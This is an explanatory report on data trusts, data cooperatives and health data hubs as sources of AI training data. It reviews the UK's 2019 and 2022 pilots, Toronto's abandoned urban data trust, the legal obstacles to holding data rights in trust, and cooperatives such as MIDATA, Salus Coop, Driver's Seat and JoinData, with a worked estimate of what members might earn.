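# Data trusts, health data hubs and data cooperatives as sources of AI training data: what the record shows

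## What are data trusts, data cooperatives and health data hubs, and why were they proposed for AI?

A data intermediary is a body that stands between those who supply data and those who use it, and sets the terms of use. The best-known forms are the data trust, the data cooperative and the national health data hub. All of them pool data from many people or organisations, because a single patient's scan is almost useless for training an AI model but a million may be very valuable. Since about 2016, governments, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed such bodies both as a source of AI training data and as a way to give the people behind the data some say in what happens to it. Most early proposals pursued only one of these aims.

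### The main forms

In a data trust, independent trustees manage data, or rights over data, under a binding duty to the people it concerns. It is modeled on the ordinary trust of English law, in which one person holds land or money for the benefit of another and a court can step in if the holder misbehaves. A data cooperative belongs to its members, who pool their data and vote on its use; Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, likens it to a credit union. A health data hub is a national or public body that gathers or links health records and grants access to approved users. The records come from people's medical care, so nobody has to join, and the most an individual can usually do is opt out.

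Developers can also go to a licensed commercial intermediary, a company that collects rights from publishers, hospitals or individuals and sells licences to AI firms. Or they can download an open or licensed training corpus, a collection of text, images or speech published under a licence. Nobody vets each user of a corpus, because its makers set the terms of use when they choose the licence. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) helped three disability organisations write their own licences for sets of 400 photographs each, intended for AI training. The organisations could prohibit particular uses in the licences, but they still worried about how anyone would monitor or enforce the terms.

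| Form | Who holds the data | Who decides on its use | To whom they owe a duty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, or the original holder while trustees hold rights over it | Trustees | The people the data concerns | Donors, the state, companies, or income from the data |
| Data cooperative | The cooperative | Members, by vote | Members as a group | Income from the data, at least on paper |
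| Health data hub | A public body, or hospitals linked to it | A public authority or access committee | The public, under health and data protection law | Taxpayers, sometimes with user fees |
| Licensed commercial intermediary | The company or its suppliers | The company, within its contracts | Its owners, and its suppliers under contract | AI developers, through licence fees |
| Open or licensed corpus | Anyone who downloads it | Its makers, once, through the licence | Usually nobody, beyond the general law | Grants, universities or companies |

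Real organisations often fit more than one row, and people use the labels loosely, as the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, acknowledged in *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people*. Even a careful legal survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), listed Genomics England, a company owned by the UK health department, among its examples of data cooperatives.

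### Supply for developers, or bargaining power for individuals

The phrase "data trust" entered British policy through a review of AI that the government commissioned from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, a former chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech. The first of their 18 recommendations, listed in the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017), was a programme to develop data trusts, which they described as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements". The programme was meant to help organisations holding data share it with organisations that wanted it for AI. Without a common framework, a hospital or manufacturer with useful records has to work out from scratch, for each developer, whether to trust it, what contract to sign and who is liable if something goes wrong.

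Both parties in the recommendation are organisations, and it does not mention the patients or customers whom the data describes. The next two recommendations, also about data supply, were that publicly funded research should publish its data in machine-readable form and that a right to read published research should by default include a right to mine it. Hall later wrote, in a foreword for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that the review had used "data trusts" broadly, to mean any institutional means of looking after data in a trustworthy way.

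Two years after the review, Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, started instead with the people whose data is collected. In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), they argued that people give away their data in small pieces that matter little alone, and that the harm comes from what the pieces reveal together. Remedies that deal with one bad decision at a time therefore arrive late and miss most of the problem. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people rights to see their data, to move it and in some cases to erase it, but few use them. Delacroix and Lawrence cite research in which some large organisations reported never having received an access request, more than fifteen years after the right was introduced. A person who exercises these rights alone also has no leverage over a large platform.

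They propose that people pool their data rights under an independent trustee, who would negotiate terms with companies and could withdraw members' data if a company broke those terms. A person signing up to a social network would name their trust, and the network would handle their data on that trust's terms. There would be many trusts, some focused on medical research and others on income or privacy, and people could move between them.

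Much of the argument is about who may be the trustee. Jack Balkin, an American constitutional lawyer, had suggested that the companies collecting the data should themselves take on fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a company cannot give users undivided loyalty while it also has to make money from their data for its shareholders, and they compare it to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes. They therefore insist on a trustee from outside the company. Trust law also helps claimants, because trustees must show that they acted loyally and prudently, whereas in a negligence claim the injured person must prove a lack of reasonable care.

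The scheme depends on a credible threat to withdraw data. That threat is weak for health data because the GDPR lets researchers refuse an erasure request that would seriously impair their study. Delacroix and Lawrence do not consider this a defect, and they accept that the law might oblige every trust to share some kinds of health data for the public good. Health data hubs operate on a similar principle.

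By 2022 advocates were making both cases at once. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher, argued in Stanford HAI's *Advancing the Case for Data Intermediaries* (2022) that an intermediary could license large, lawful datasets to AI developers and leave individuals in control of their data. In her example, a person lets both a clinic and a DNA-testing company consult their genome through the intermediary without giving up the rights to it. King also wanted the law to make large companies hand the personal data they hold to a trusted third party. The pilots had used only one sense of "data trust" at a time, Hall and Pesenti's in 2019 and the legal one in 2022.

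### What a trustee can hold

Lawyers disagreed about whether data is something a trustee can hold. A legal report that the ODI commissioned in 2019 concluded that data is not property and so cannot be held in trust. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that co-wrote the report, the ODI called UK trust law "inappropriate" for the purpose and recommended a search for suitable corporate structures. The ODI states that its own data trusts "are not legal trusts".

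Patient records are hard to treat as property because someone can copy one without depriving the hospital of it. Partly for this reason, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that information in itself is "neither rivalrous nor independent" and does not belong in the new category of property it was proposing for digital assets, as Pinsent Masons' *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions* reported in 2024. Parliament has since passed the reform. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* notes that the courts will decide the limits of the category, so the exclusion of information is the Commission's view, not a rule in the Act.

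Delacroix and Lawrence think it doesn't matter whether data is property, because a trustee always holds a right. When a solicitor keeps clients' money in a bank account, for example, the solicitor has only a claim against the bank, and English law treats that claim as held on trust. Ben McFarlane, a specialist in trust law, also argued in Oxford Law Blogs' *Data Trusts and Defining Property* (2019) that a contractual right of access to a database can be held on trust, whether or not the data in it is property.

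Personal rights under the GDPR are harder to put into a trust. They could go in if a person could assign them to a trustee, which McFarlane called "a big 'if'". Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for them. It does not mention the rights to access, move or erase data, which a bargaining trustee would need, and Delacroix and Lawrence conceded that only new legislation would settle the matter. Seven years later, Choksi and colleagues still list this as an obstacle. A smaller obstacle is that English law generally requires a trust with a purpose but no named beneficiaries to be charitable. McFarlane's workaround for non-charitable purpose trusts is to use the law of places such as the Cayman Islands. An abstract in The Living Library's *Data Types, Data Doubts, Data Trusts* contends that American trust law cannot accommodate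 general data trusts.

A trustee can fairly safely hold contractual powers, such as the power to grant or refuse access to a database. But the law does not yet provide the tool that would turn a trust into a union for data subjects.

### De-identified and anonymised data

Organisations normally remove names, addresses and similar direct identifiers from personal records before sharing them, which produces de-identified data. UK law usually classes this as "pseudonymised", which means it is still personal data and data protection law still applies. The standard example is a hospital file with a code number in place of each name, where the hospital keeps the list of codes. Anonymised data is data from which nobody can reasonably identify a person, and *Introduction to anonymisation*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, confirms that data protection law does not apply to it. Organisations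 confuse the two, and Wiggin's *Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* cites the regulator's warning that a database its owner believes to be anonymous may only be pseudonymised. Even with names removed, a birth month and the date of an operation may together identify one person.

Whether a file counts as personal data can also depend on who holds it. A hub that keeps the codes holds personal data, but a developer who receives the file and has no realistic way to get the codes may not. Taylor Wessing's *New ICO guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* describes this relative approach in the UK regulator's guidance of March 2025, and the EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in EDPS v SRB in September 2025. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the court also held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation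 collects their data. A hub therefore cannot avoid telling patients about a transfer on the ground that the recipient will be unable to identify them.

This creates a problem for data trusts set up as legal trusts, because rights to access, move and erase data exist only for personal data. Once a dataset is truly anonymous, data protection law no longer binds its developers, and the trustees have no such rights to exercise.

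### Three routes to a developer

Suppose a health data hub holds a million chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports, and a company wants to train a model that spots early tumours.

The simplest route is a download. The hub approves the company's application and removes the names from the data. The company signs an agreement and copies the files to its own machines, where it can use whatever computing power and software it likes. After that, the hub has no technical way to recall the copies and must rely on the contract for control.

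Alternatively, the company's staff log in to a secure data environment, a controlled computer platform where approved users analyse data without taking the records away. They bring their code and run it on the X-rays there. Anything they want to take out, such as a table of results or a chart, first goes through output checking, at a checkpoint often called an airlock. The company can use only the processors and tools that the platform offers, which matters a great deal when training a large model.

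On the remaining route, the company trains its model inside the environment and exports only the weights, the numbers set by training. In a variant called federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the updates, which Garrido-Merchán describes as producing a shared model without pooling the raw data. Either way, the developer gets a trained model without ever possessing the X-rays. Patients' privacy depends on how much information from the X-rays the weights retain. One known attack, membership inference, tests whether a given person's record was in the training set.

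Many public data bodies judge such requests by the Five Safes, a checklist that statisticians at the UK's Office for National Statistics devised in the early 2000s for researchers working with confidential figures. It has five headings:

- **Safe projects:** is the proposed use lawful, ethical and worth doing?
- **Safe people:** do the users have the training to handle the data properly, and can someone hold them to account?
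- **Safe settings:** does the place where they work prevent copying and misuse?
- **Safe data:** has the body removed identifying detail that the project does not need?
- **Safe outputs:** could the results reveal anything about an individual?

A body can accept more risk under one heading if it is strict under the others. A download gives up most of the protection of a safe setting, so safety depends heavily on the data itself and on the people who receive it. A secure data environment keeps the records in place, so staff can allow richer ones. When a model is exported, protection depends mainly on safe outputs, and here the checklist is dated, because a checker can spot a cell in a table of averages that describes only two patients but cannot read ten million weights in that way.

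### Four tests

Four questions distinguish a working source of AI training data from a proposal for one. They are crude tests, and a body could pass all four while giving the people in its records no say.

1. Did it open? Opening means admitting a first member, signing a first supplier or accepting a first application. A launch event or a design study does not count.
2. Did it hold data? For a data trust in the legal sense, enforceable rights over data count as well as the records themselves.
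3. Did an AI developer train on that data? Ordinary statistical research does not count, and neither does testing a finished model on the records, useful as that often is.
4. Does it still run, as of December 2026? Where it does not, the reason matters: a project that ended on schedule is a different case from a body that lost its funding, its members or its legal permission.

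## What happened to the data trusts that were piloted?

None of the three data trusts that the British government paid to pilot in 2019 opened, and neither did the one that a sister company of Google planned for Toronto. Three more British pilots followed in 2022, this time starting from trust law. The 2019 pilots are the most instructive because the teams published their reasoning along with their results.

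### Wildlife, food waste and Greenwich

In a January 2019 press release, *Digital revolution to use the power of data*, the UK government promised the pilot programme more than £700,000 and called it a world first. The ODI ran the programme with the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence from December 2018 to the end of March 2019. Each pilot had a partner with a data problem. Lawyers studied what legal form a trust could take, and specialists in public participation studied how it would make decisions. The ODI's idea was that organisations holding data would hand some control over it to independent trustees, who would decide which data requests to grant.

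The wildlife pilot came closest to being a source of AI training data. WILDLABS Tech Hub, a partnership of conservation charities and technologists, wanted to pool photographs of animals and animal products, along with shipping invoices, so that developers could train an image recogniser for border officers to run on their phones. It also wanted to pool camera-trap pictures and sound recordings to train systems that would alert rangers to a gunshot or an illegal fishing boat. Researchers and charities around the world held the pictures and worried about uses they had not foreseen. Some had labelled the pictures wrongly or by their own definitions.

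Bunting and Lansdell (2019), in *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, a study of all three pilots, thought a wildlife trust would need wide discretion because its suppliers were too many and too varied to approve every request. The suppliers would need ways to see and influence the trust's decisions. A working group of core partners would first have to settle the trust's purpose, since the people interviewed liked the idea of a trust but agreed much less about what it was for. For the camera-trap and sound data, the most immediate opportunity was free hosting by cloud companies, and it was unclear what a trust would add. When the Open Data Institute (2019) published the results, WILDLABS was still looking for money to set up a trust.

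The food waste pilot had little to do with AI. WRAP, a British non-profit that works on waste, wanted to know whether a trust could help manufacturers and retailers measure food lost along their supply chains. WRAP already ran voluntary schemes in which companies supplied figures and could compare themselves with their peers. They took part because they trusted WRAP to keep the figures secure. A trust might have added sales data, which companies regard as very sensitive.

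The team looked at decision processes that industry already used. WRAP has a working group for each sector, and the TeX contract club, a shared set of rules in the savings industry, can be changed only if a majority in each affected group agrees. The team concluded that a trust might have some value but that the evidence did not show whether the benefits would outweigh the costs and risks. One interviewee thought a trust could make things easier to set up, but added, "Whether it would materially change the outcomes I don't know".

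The data in the Greenwich pilot came from sensors that the London borough and the Greater London Authority (GLA), the mayor's administration, were testing in parking spaces for coaches, electric cars and car clubs, and in the communal heating of a council housing block. A trust might have combined the parking data with commercially sensitive information from car clubs and charging point suppliers. The aims were cleaner transport and lower energy use, and nobody had a particular AI model in mind.

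Burall, Lansdell and Prior, writing for the participation charity Involve, proposed a decision process in *Greater London Authority/Royal Borough of Greenwich data trust pilot*. The funders and future trustees would first agree on a purpose. A "mini public", a small group recruited to represent residents' views, would then help write the rules on who could have the data and for what. Trustees would apply those rules to each request, and a standing panel of residents and other interested parties would review the trustees' performance and advise on hard cases. Burall and colleagues also raised the possibility of a public veto like the one at the SAIL Databank, a Welsh store of health records whose consumer panel can stop a research proposal. The process was generic because the parking and heating projects were not far enough along to design one around them.

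Involve also asked 15 Londoners for their views at a paid workshop on 15 March 2019, about two weeks before the pilot ended. They accepted data sharing for the common good if someone could prove the benefit. The heating sensors bothered them more than the parking sensors because the heating data came from inside people's homes, and they did not want insurers to see the parking data. They also had little faith in councils or government to run a trust. Burall and colleagues acknowledge that 15 people cannot speak for London, but the workshop was the only part of the pilot in which members of the public had a say.

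Two months later the ODI advised London's digital advisers to define a clear purpose, understand everyone's incentives and start small to prove the need, according to the minutes in the Greater London Authority's *Smart London Board* (2019). The GLA's *Smarter London Together Roadmap 2018–21* (2021) mentions the pilot in one sentence, as one of several experiences that shaped the city's charters on public space and new technology. London then chose nearly the opposite of a data trust, in which data owners give up some control over decisions about their data. The city's data principles, agreed in November 2020, favour a federated system that "respects the sovereignty of data owners". London used its existing data platform, the London Datastore, to share data instead, and Wauben's *Local data sharing* (2025) still described it as the GLA's tool for problems that require shared data.

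None of the three pilots became a standing trust. A year after they ended, Hardinges (2020) wrote in *Data trusts in 2020*, published by the ODI, that people often asked him for an example of an existing data trust. He answered with a long list of organisations that resembled one, such as UK Biobank, which holds health data and samples from about half a million volunteers. He described the ODI's own pilots only as "first attempts to experiment".

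### A new legal structure each time

The ODI's lawyers, from Queen Mary University of London, BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons, advised against an ordinary legal trust, partly because it is disputed whether data counts as property. They also had a more practical objection: trustees must manage a trust for its beneficiaries, so any benefit to the wider public is "at best a secondary aim" (quoted from their report in IFC Review's *Data Trusts in Guernsey*). The trustees would also have to be independent of the beneficiaries, here the organisations supplying and using the data.

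Emily Barwell, a solicitor at BPE who worked on the research, described problems with the alternatives too in SCL's *Introducing Data Trusts* (2019). A contract among all the parties binds only those who sign it, which is awkward when suppliers and users keep changing, and it does not create an independent steward. A company is more flexible, with its directors as the stewards, but their duties to the company may conflict with their duties to the data trust. A community interest company, a British form for social enterprises, has its own regulator, but it was unclear whether that regulator would accept a data trust. Barwell also described a hypothetical public regulator that would set a standard for all data trusts, but setting it up would need government support and take a long time.

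The lawyers concluded that each trust needs its own structure and rules, as Pinsent Masons reported. This weakened the case for data trusts in the 2017 review of AI, which had favoured them because they would be repeatable. An organisation that has to design a new legal structure for each trust saves little compared with negotiating each data deal from scratch. The ODI responded by asking for template agreements and more guidance.

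Paul Buckle, a lawyer, argues in IFC Review that Guernsey law already solves most of this. It defines property broadly enough to include rights over data, and it allows a trust to serve a purpose, with a separate "enforcer" to hold the trustee to it. Buckle works for a trust company, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his argument is sound on its own terms. It suggests that English law was a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2019, at least for organisations willing to go offshore, which a council would probably find hard to explain to its residents.

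### Toronto's urban data trust

Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, announced in October 2017 that it would redevelop Quayside, a 12-acre site on Toronto's waterfront, as a neighbourhood full of sensors. Its partner was Waterfront Toronto, the public agency responsible for the land. Critics asked who would control the data, and a year later the company proposed giving control to an independent body.

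In its final version, the "urban data trust" would have approved or refused every plan to collect "urban data", meaning data gathered in streets, parks and other shared places. Every applicant, including Sidewalk Labs, would have had to submit a risk assessment. Collectors would normally have removed identifying details and then made the data public. Despite its name, the trust was planned as a non-profit body, not a trust in the legal sense.

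The proposal did not reassure people. Burall and colleagues, who followed the case for their Greenwich work, describe residents who felt like "lab rats". They also cite criticism that the company's original 196-page proposal left open who would own the algorithms and profit from the knowledge. Then leaked documents suggested that Sidewalk Labs planned for 350 acres instead of 12, and opponents started the #BlockSidewalk campaign in early 2019.

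Consent was the harder problem, because a person walking down a street cannot refuse a sensor. Hardinges suggests that a data trust may be useful here, as a way for a community to consent where individuals cannot. In Toronto, though, Sidewalk Labs wanted to collect the data and had also designed the body that would consent on residents' behalf. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser to Sidewalk Labs in October 2018 because the company would not guarantee that other firms would remove identifying details as soon as they collected the data.

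The serving commissioner, Brian Beamish, raised concerns about the trust in September 2019, including its overlap with the work of existing regulators, and urged the province to modernise its privacy law. The following month Waterfront Toronto made Sidewalk Labs drop the urban data trust and took charge of data governance itself. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020 and blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. That may well explain why Quayside was never built, but the data trust had been dropped six months earlier.

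### The 2022 pilots and the missing right

The Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme that Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, tested their version of a data trust, in which people pool their own rights under a trustee. In 2022 it announced three pilots. These were meant to benefit people this time, rather than organisations: residents of Brixham, a fishing town in Devon; families in Born in Scotland, a study that follows children from birth; and patients, through a general practice data trust for family doctors' records.

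All three faced the same gap in the law, because it is doubtful that people can hand their GDPR rights to a trustee. Buckle quotes the European Commission's view, from its 2020 proposal for a law on data sharing, that these rights "cannot be conferred or delegated to a data cooperative". The Commission was writing about cooperatives in a draft EU law, so its view doesn't settle the question for a British trust. But its reason, that only the individual can exercise such rights, applies just as well to a trustee.

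Buckle's workaround is for people to transfer their data but keep their rights over it, which they could then use against the trustee. This might suit a birth study, where researchers collect new data and families mainly want someone trustworthy to look after it. It would do much less for a town like Brixham, whose trustee would have a copy of the residents' data but no power over a supermarket or phone company that had its own copy. The general practice trust had a different problem. Surgeries have to keep medical records whether or not their patients set up a trust, so a threat to withdraw the records would have little effect.

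### Who pays, and who gives up control

Burall and colleagues gave what they called ballpark costs for the process they designed for Greenwich. Consulting the public and other interested parties would cost £120,000 to £220,000 while the trust was being set up, then £20,000 to £70,000 a year, plus £5,000 to £20,000 for each exceptional case. Over ten years that comes to between £320,000 and £920,000, excluding exceptional cases, dedicated staff, lawyers and computer systems. UKAuthority reported that the ODI also admitted it could not easily estimate the effort needed to build and run a trust.

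None of the pilots found a customer to cover such costs. Pinsent Masons noted that the studies had concentrated on not-for-profit trusts and did not settle who would pay in the long run, which led some people to ask whether trusts should be allowed to make a profit. AI developers are the obvious customers, but many of the data holders interviewed wanted to reserve their data for non-profit use, or feared that companies would keep all the value. One member of the London workshop said, "Don't sell it to anyone". Bunting and Lansdell thought a ban on commercial use would usually be self-defeating, and suggested that each trust should have a policy for sharing the value. A trust doesn't have to charge if the organisations contributing data are willing to fund it, as Hardinges points out, but no contributor came forward to do so in 2019.

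Many of the data holders also wanted to decide precisely what others could do with their data, and some expected a veto over who could use it and why. Bunting and Lansdell explain that a trust cannot work like that, because useful projects stall if every holder has a veto, and the most powerful or best informed tend to win if holders vote. Trustees therefore need the freedom to overrule the data holders, which is a lot to ask of a company or council that can choose not to share its data.

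This leaves data trusts with a narrow role. Bunting and Lansdell observe that an ordinary data-sharing agreement is enough where everyone's incentives agree. A trust is needed only where incentives conflict, which is also where data holders have the most reason to stay out. There may be a middle ground, where the holders disagree but all stand to gain substantially, but the food waste pilot did not establish whether it exists. A large budget is not enough to create one. Bunting and Lansdell mention inBloom, a $100 million scheme to share school data in the United States, which closed after barely a year because it failed to win enough support.

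Governments could solve the supply problem through compulsion. The ODI suggested that they might sometimes require data trusts, for example to open up a market to competition, and Hardinges describes a proposal for the state to seize the user data of anticompetitive platforms and place it in an independent trust. But the result would look more like a public authority than a trust that people choose to join.

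### Did the pilots get a fair trial?

The 2019 pilots and Toronto's trust fail the first three of the four tests. They admitted no members or suppliers, they held no data or rights over data (WRAP's figures came from schemes it already ran), and no developer trained on anything they supplied. They differ on the fourth test, since the ODI's pilots ended on schedule while Toronto's trust lost the backing of its public partner. The announcement of the three 2022 pilots does not count towards passing any of the tests.

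Defenders of the Open Data Institute (ODI) would say that its pilots were meant to plan data trusts rather than open them. Despite its title, the ODI's *UK's first data trusts to tackle illegal wildlife trade and food waste* gives the aim of the first stage as a blueprint and recommendations. The ODI also explained at the time that it was deliberately leaving the details of the structure open while it looked at what made organisations anxious about pooling data. The pilots lasted four months at most, and Burall and colleagues estimated that the public consultation needed to set up a trust would take six to twelve. If so, none of the trusts could have opened during the pilots, whatever the merits of the idea.

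That defence is fair in that the ODI's pilots don't prove data trusts can't work. But they also can't support the favourable findings the ODI published with them, such as that data trusts give individuals and smaller organisations a greater say over data. No trust had operated, so that finding described what trustees ought to do rather than what any had done. The ODI also reported "huge demand" for data trusts, but a year later Hardinges wrote that much of the demand had been "top down", in the form of high-level proposals.

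The short timetable also explains only part of what happened. More time might have produced a clear purpose for the wildlife trust, and more money might have launched it, but another year seems less likely to have persuaded food companies to give up control of their sales figures. The pilots' findings on incentives are probably their most reliable, because the interviewees were the people who would have had to hand over the data.

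Some of the organisations on Hardinges' list do pool data for others, and they ease the problem in different ways. HiLo collects data from around 3,500 ships and returns analyses of safety risks that the shipping companies could not produce alone. UK Biobank is a charitable company whose directors have the duties of charity trustees, which makes it about as close to the ODI's definition as any existing body. It recruited its own volunteers and collected much of its data directly from them, but it relies on other bodies for linked records such as hospital admissions.

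## Have data cooperatives and licensed intermediaries lasted?

Data cooperatives got further than data trusts. Four, in Switzerland, Spain, the United States and the Netherlands, opened, took in members and supplied data to people who used it. Only the Swiss one, MIDATA, clearly still runs in 2026 as a cooperative that the people whose data it holds can join and govern. None of the four names an AI developer among the users of its data. Governments have also set up licensing schemes for data intermediaries. India's grew very large by moving bank data to lenders, while those in the European Union and Japan have stayed small.

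| Cooperative | Started | Members | Money | Users of the data | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDATA (Switzerland) | 2015 | Account holders who choose to join | Projects on its platform | Medical researchers | Running |
| Salus Coop (Barcelona) | 2017 | Citizens, 46 at the start | Partly a public grant | A hospital research institute | Unclear; active in 2024 |
| Driver's Seat (US) | 2019 | Gig drivers, perhaps only ten by 2024 | Grants and sales to cities | Planners and regulators | App survives in a university project |
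| JoinData (Netherlands) | 2017 | Farm companies and associations | Members' start-up money, then fees | Farm software firms and advisers | Probably running; in use in late 2024 |

### Four cooperatives

Researchers at ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences wrote the software behind the MIDATA cooperative. According to MIDATA's *My Data*, people open an account, keep their health data there in encrypted form and choose which research projects may use it. Account holders can also join the cooperative and vote on its policies at a general assembly. Members elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests, but each person decides whether to share their data and can withdraw it at any time.

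MIDATA's members vote on policy and on the reviewers, but not on whether a particular person's records go to a particular project. This protects people who disagree with the majority. It also means MIDATA cannot promise a developer a dataset of a given size, because each project has to recruit its own participants. Most of the projects are apps that collect data for one purpose. One of them, SERO, helps people at risk of suicide and won Swiss health awards in 2024 and 2026.

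MIDATA quotes a 2026 study by Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski, which compared several health data intermediaries and found that MIDATA's model "empowers the people involved the most". That may well be right, but MIDATA doesn't publish a membership figure or accounts alongside the quote, so it is hard to tell how many account holders use their vote. MIDATA also planned national cooperatives on a shared platform. More than ten years after it started, it still describes research across them as a future plan.

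Salus Coop has the best evidence of what people want in return for health data. Its founders spent the second half of 2016 on a feasibility study, in which 34 citizens, data holders and data users compared individual, public, private and collective control of data. In 2018, after the cooperative had opened, 600 people judged more than 8,000 scenarios, saying in each whether they would donate their data. The scenarios differed in who was asking, which data they wanted, what the research was for and how they would share the results.

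Salus Coop reports that people agreed to share their data 87% of the time when a public body or university wanted to study chronic or rare diseases and would publish openly. They agreed 72% of the time when a private company proposed the same research on the same terms, and 64% when a public body would keep the results closed. Agreement was much lower for most other combinations, at 38% overall. No incentive, including money, changed the answers.

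Salus Coop then wrote a licence for donated data. It allows only research on chronic and rare diseases by non-commercial bodies that share their results for free, and donors can change their minds at any time. This excludes companies, although most respondents would have accepted a company that published its results. It also excludes most AI developers, the customers most likely to pay.

The survey asked about a hypothetical request, so it may exaggerate how many people would really donate. The cooperative's first large test came with COVID-19. The Vall d’Hebron Research Institute, the research arm of a Barcelona hospital, announced in *Vall d’Hebron and Salus.Coop sign a cooperation agreement* (2021) that any citizen could donate data to its studies through the cooperative's mobile app. The work included checking a Spanish questionnaire on exercise for people with disabilities, possibly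 with data from fitness trackers. This was ordinary medical research, and according to the institute, a public programme for the social economy paid part of the cooperative's costs.

Three years later, Tempini and Doughty (2024), in *Still unproven*, reported on interviews with the managers of Salus Coop and the Liverpool Civic Data Cooperative. Tempini and Doughty believed this might be the first independent study of health data cooperatives, more than a decade after the first cooperatives appeared. The managers faced specific problems in running research day to day but had no specific strategies for dealing with them, partly because other matters always seemed more urgent. Tempini and Doughty concluded that the model was still largely unproven.

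Driver's Seat offered its members a more immediate benefit, a free app that logged their hours, miles and pay. With the driver's permission, it drew on the records of Uber, Lyft and similar companies. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, one of its funders, drivers could see at the end of the day what they had really earned and which company had paid best. Hays Witt, its co-founder, told the Mozilla Foundation, another funder, that drivers could not otherwise get this analysis. Users could become members, who were entitled to a share of any profits and could stand for election to the board.

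The profits were supposed to come from cities. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported that Driver's Seat sold aggregate data to municipalities, and the DRK Foundation describes sales to local and state governments for planning, policy and enforcement. Cities needed the data because gig companies kept most of it to themselves. In 2022 the cooperative was expanding into three new markets and hiring engineers.

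By March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory listed Driver's Seat as being in a phase of "reflection and introspection", with ten members and difficulty finding funding. The membership figure may be unreliable, because the same entry lists eight years of operation for a cooperative that was only about five years old. Later that year *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (2024) placed Driver's Seat under the Worker's Algorithm Observatory, a research group at Princeton University that investigates how platforms treat workers. Apple's store still offered the app in June 2026 as the Observatory's *WAO Driver's Seat*. According to its listing, the app will always be free, and drivers can contribute their data to research. In January 2026 the group's home page featured a different tool, FairFare. Drivers can still use the Driver's Seat app, but the business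 of selling data on their behalf seems to have ended.

JoinData appears to have many more users than the others, but it is the least like a cooperative of individuals. It grew out of a Dutch precision dairy farming project, and its founding partners were the cattle breeder CRV, the farm supplier Agrifirm and the dairy company FrieslandCampina. JoinData lists later members including Rabobank, a group of accountants, the farmers' organisation LTO and companies in sugar, starch and pork. Farmers themselves are not members. They have an account where they can switch permission on or off for each company that wants their data. Around 2020, some 16,500 farmers had connected and about 40 organisations received data this way.

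Farmers still have some indirect say, because several of the members are farmers' cooperatives or associations. Much of the data that moves through JoinData is routine. In *What is JoinData?*, the farm software company AgroVision gives delivery notes and invoices as examples, and reports that dairy and pig businesses were using the platform in October 2024. The founding members paid to start it, and the plan was for software firms and eventually farmers to cover the running costs. AgroVision confirms that JoinData charges it for support and maintenance and bills the farmer for a subscription. JoinData is a modest service for moving paperwork between companies that already trade with each other, and farmers join because it saves them trouble.

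### Why joining is hard to sell

A single record is worth so little that each prospective member can see the cooperative will do just as well without them. A cooperative can therefore fail even if most people would be glad to have one.

The benefits also reach people who aren't members. If 10,000 patients pool their scans and a developer trains a better model for finding tumours, hospitals will use it on every patient. A credit union avoids this problem because only members can borrow from it. A data cooperative could charge for its data and pay members, but it can't reserve the medical benefit for them, and most members of a health cooperative would not want it to.

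To govern a data cooperative, members also have to read proposals, attend meetings and understand what a researcher intends to do, though one vote among thousands rarely decides anything. Cooperatives elsewhere in health care struggle to recruit members and keep them active. MIDATA and Driver's Seat both coped by letting people use the service without becoming members. This makes contributing easy but leaves decisions to the minority who join, and the people whose data matters most may not be among them.

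Like the trustee in the Brixham pilot, a cooperative rarely controls the only copy of its members' data. A buyer who finds its price or conditions too demanding can try the original holder, such as Uber or a hospital, which usually has more records and a single legal department to deal with. Collective pools of text and speech avoid some of this difficulty because volunteers contribute material made for the purpose.

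People sign up for a private, immediate benefit. Drivers wanted the earnings analysis, and farmers wanted their invoices in the right software. But they have not necessarily agreed to much else, and a cooperative that wanted to license their data for AI training would have to ask them again.

### What a member might earn

Suppose a cooperative licenses its members' records to an AI developer. Let *p* be the yearly price per record, *c* the yearly cost of serving each member, *F* the fixed yearly cost of staff, lawyers and a secure platform, and *n* the number of members. If everyone consents and the cooperative pays out all its profit, each member receives

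*p* − *c* − *F*/*n*.

In this example, *c* is €5 and *F* is €250,000, which would pay for a very small organisation. These figures and the two prices below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| Members | Income each at €50 a record | Income each at €10 a record |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −€5 | −€45 |
| 10,000 | €20 | −€20 |
| 100,000 | €42.50 | €2.50 |
| 1,000,000 | €44.75 | €4.75 |

At the higher price the cooperative breaks even at about 5,600 members, and at the lower price it needs 50,000. Growth helps at first by spreading the fixed costs, but no member can earn more than *p* − *c*. The price would probably also fall as the pool grew, since each extra record improves a model less. A member who spends two hours a year on meetings and votes, and values that time at €15 an hour, gives up €30, which is more than the payment in a cooperative of 10,000 at the higher price.

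The result is different for rare data. If 2,000 people with an uncommon disease hold detailed records worth €500 each, the same formula gives each of them €370 a year. Such a group is also easier to organise, because patients' associations often exist already and members care about the research. The case for a cooperative that pays its members is strongest for these groups and weak for ordinary consumer or health records.

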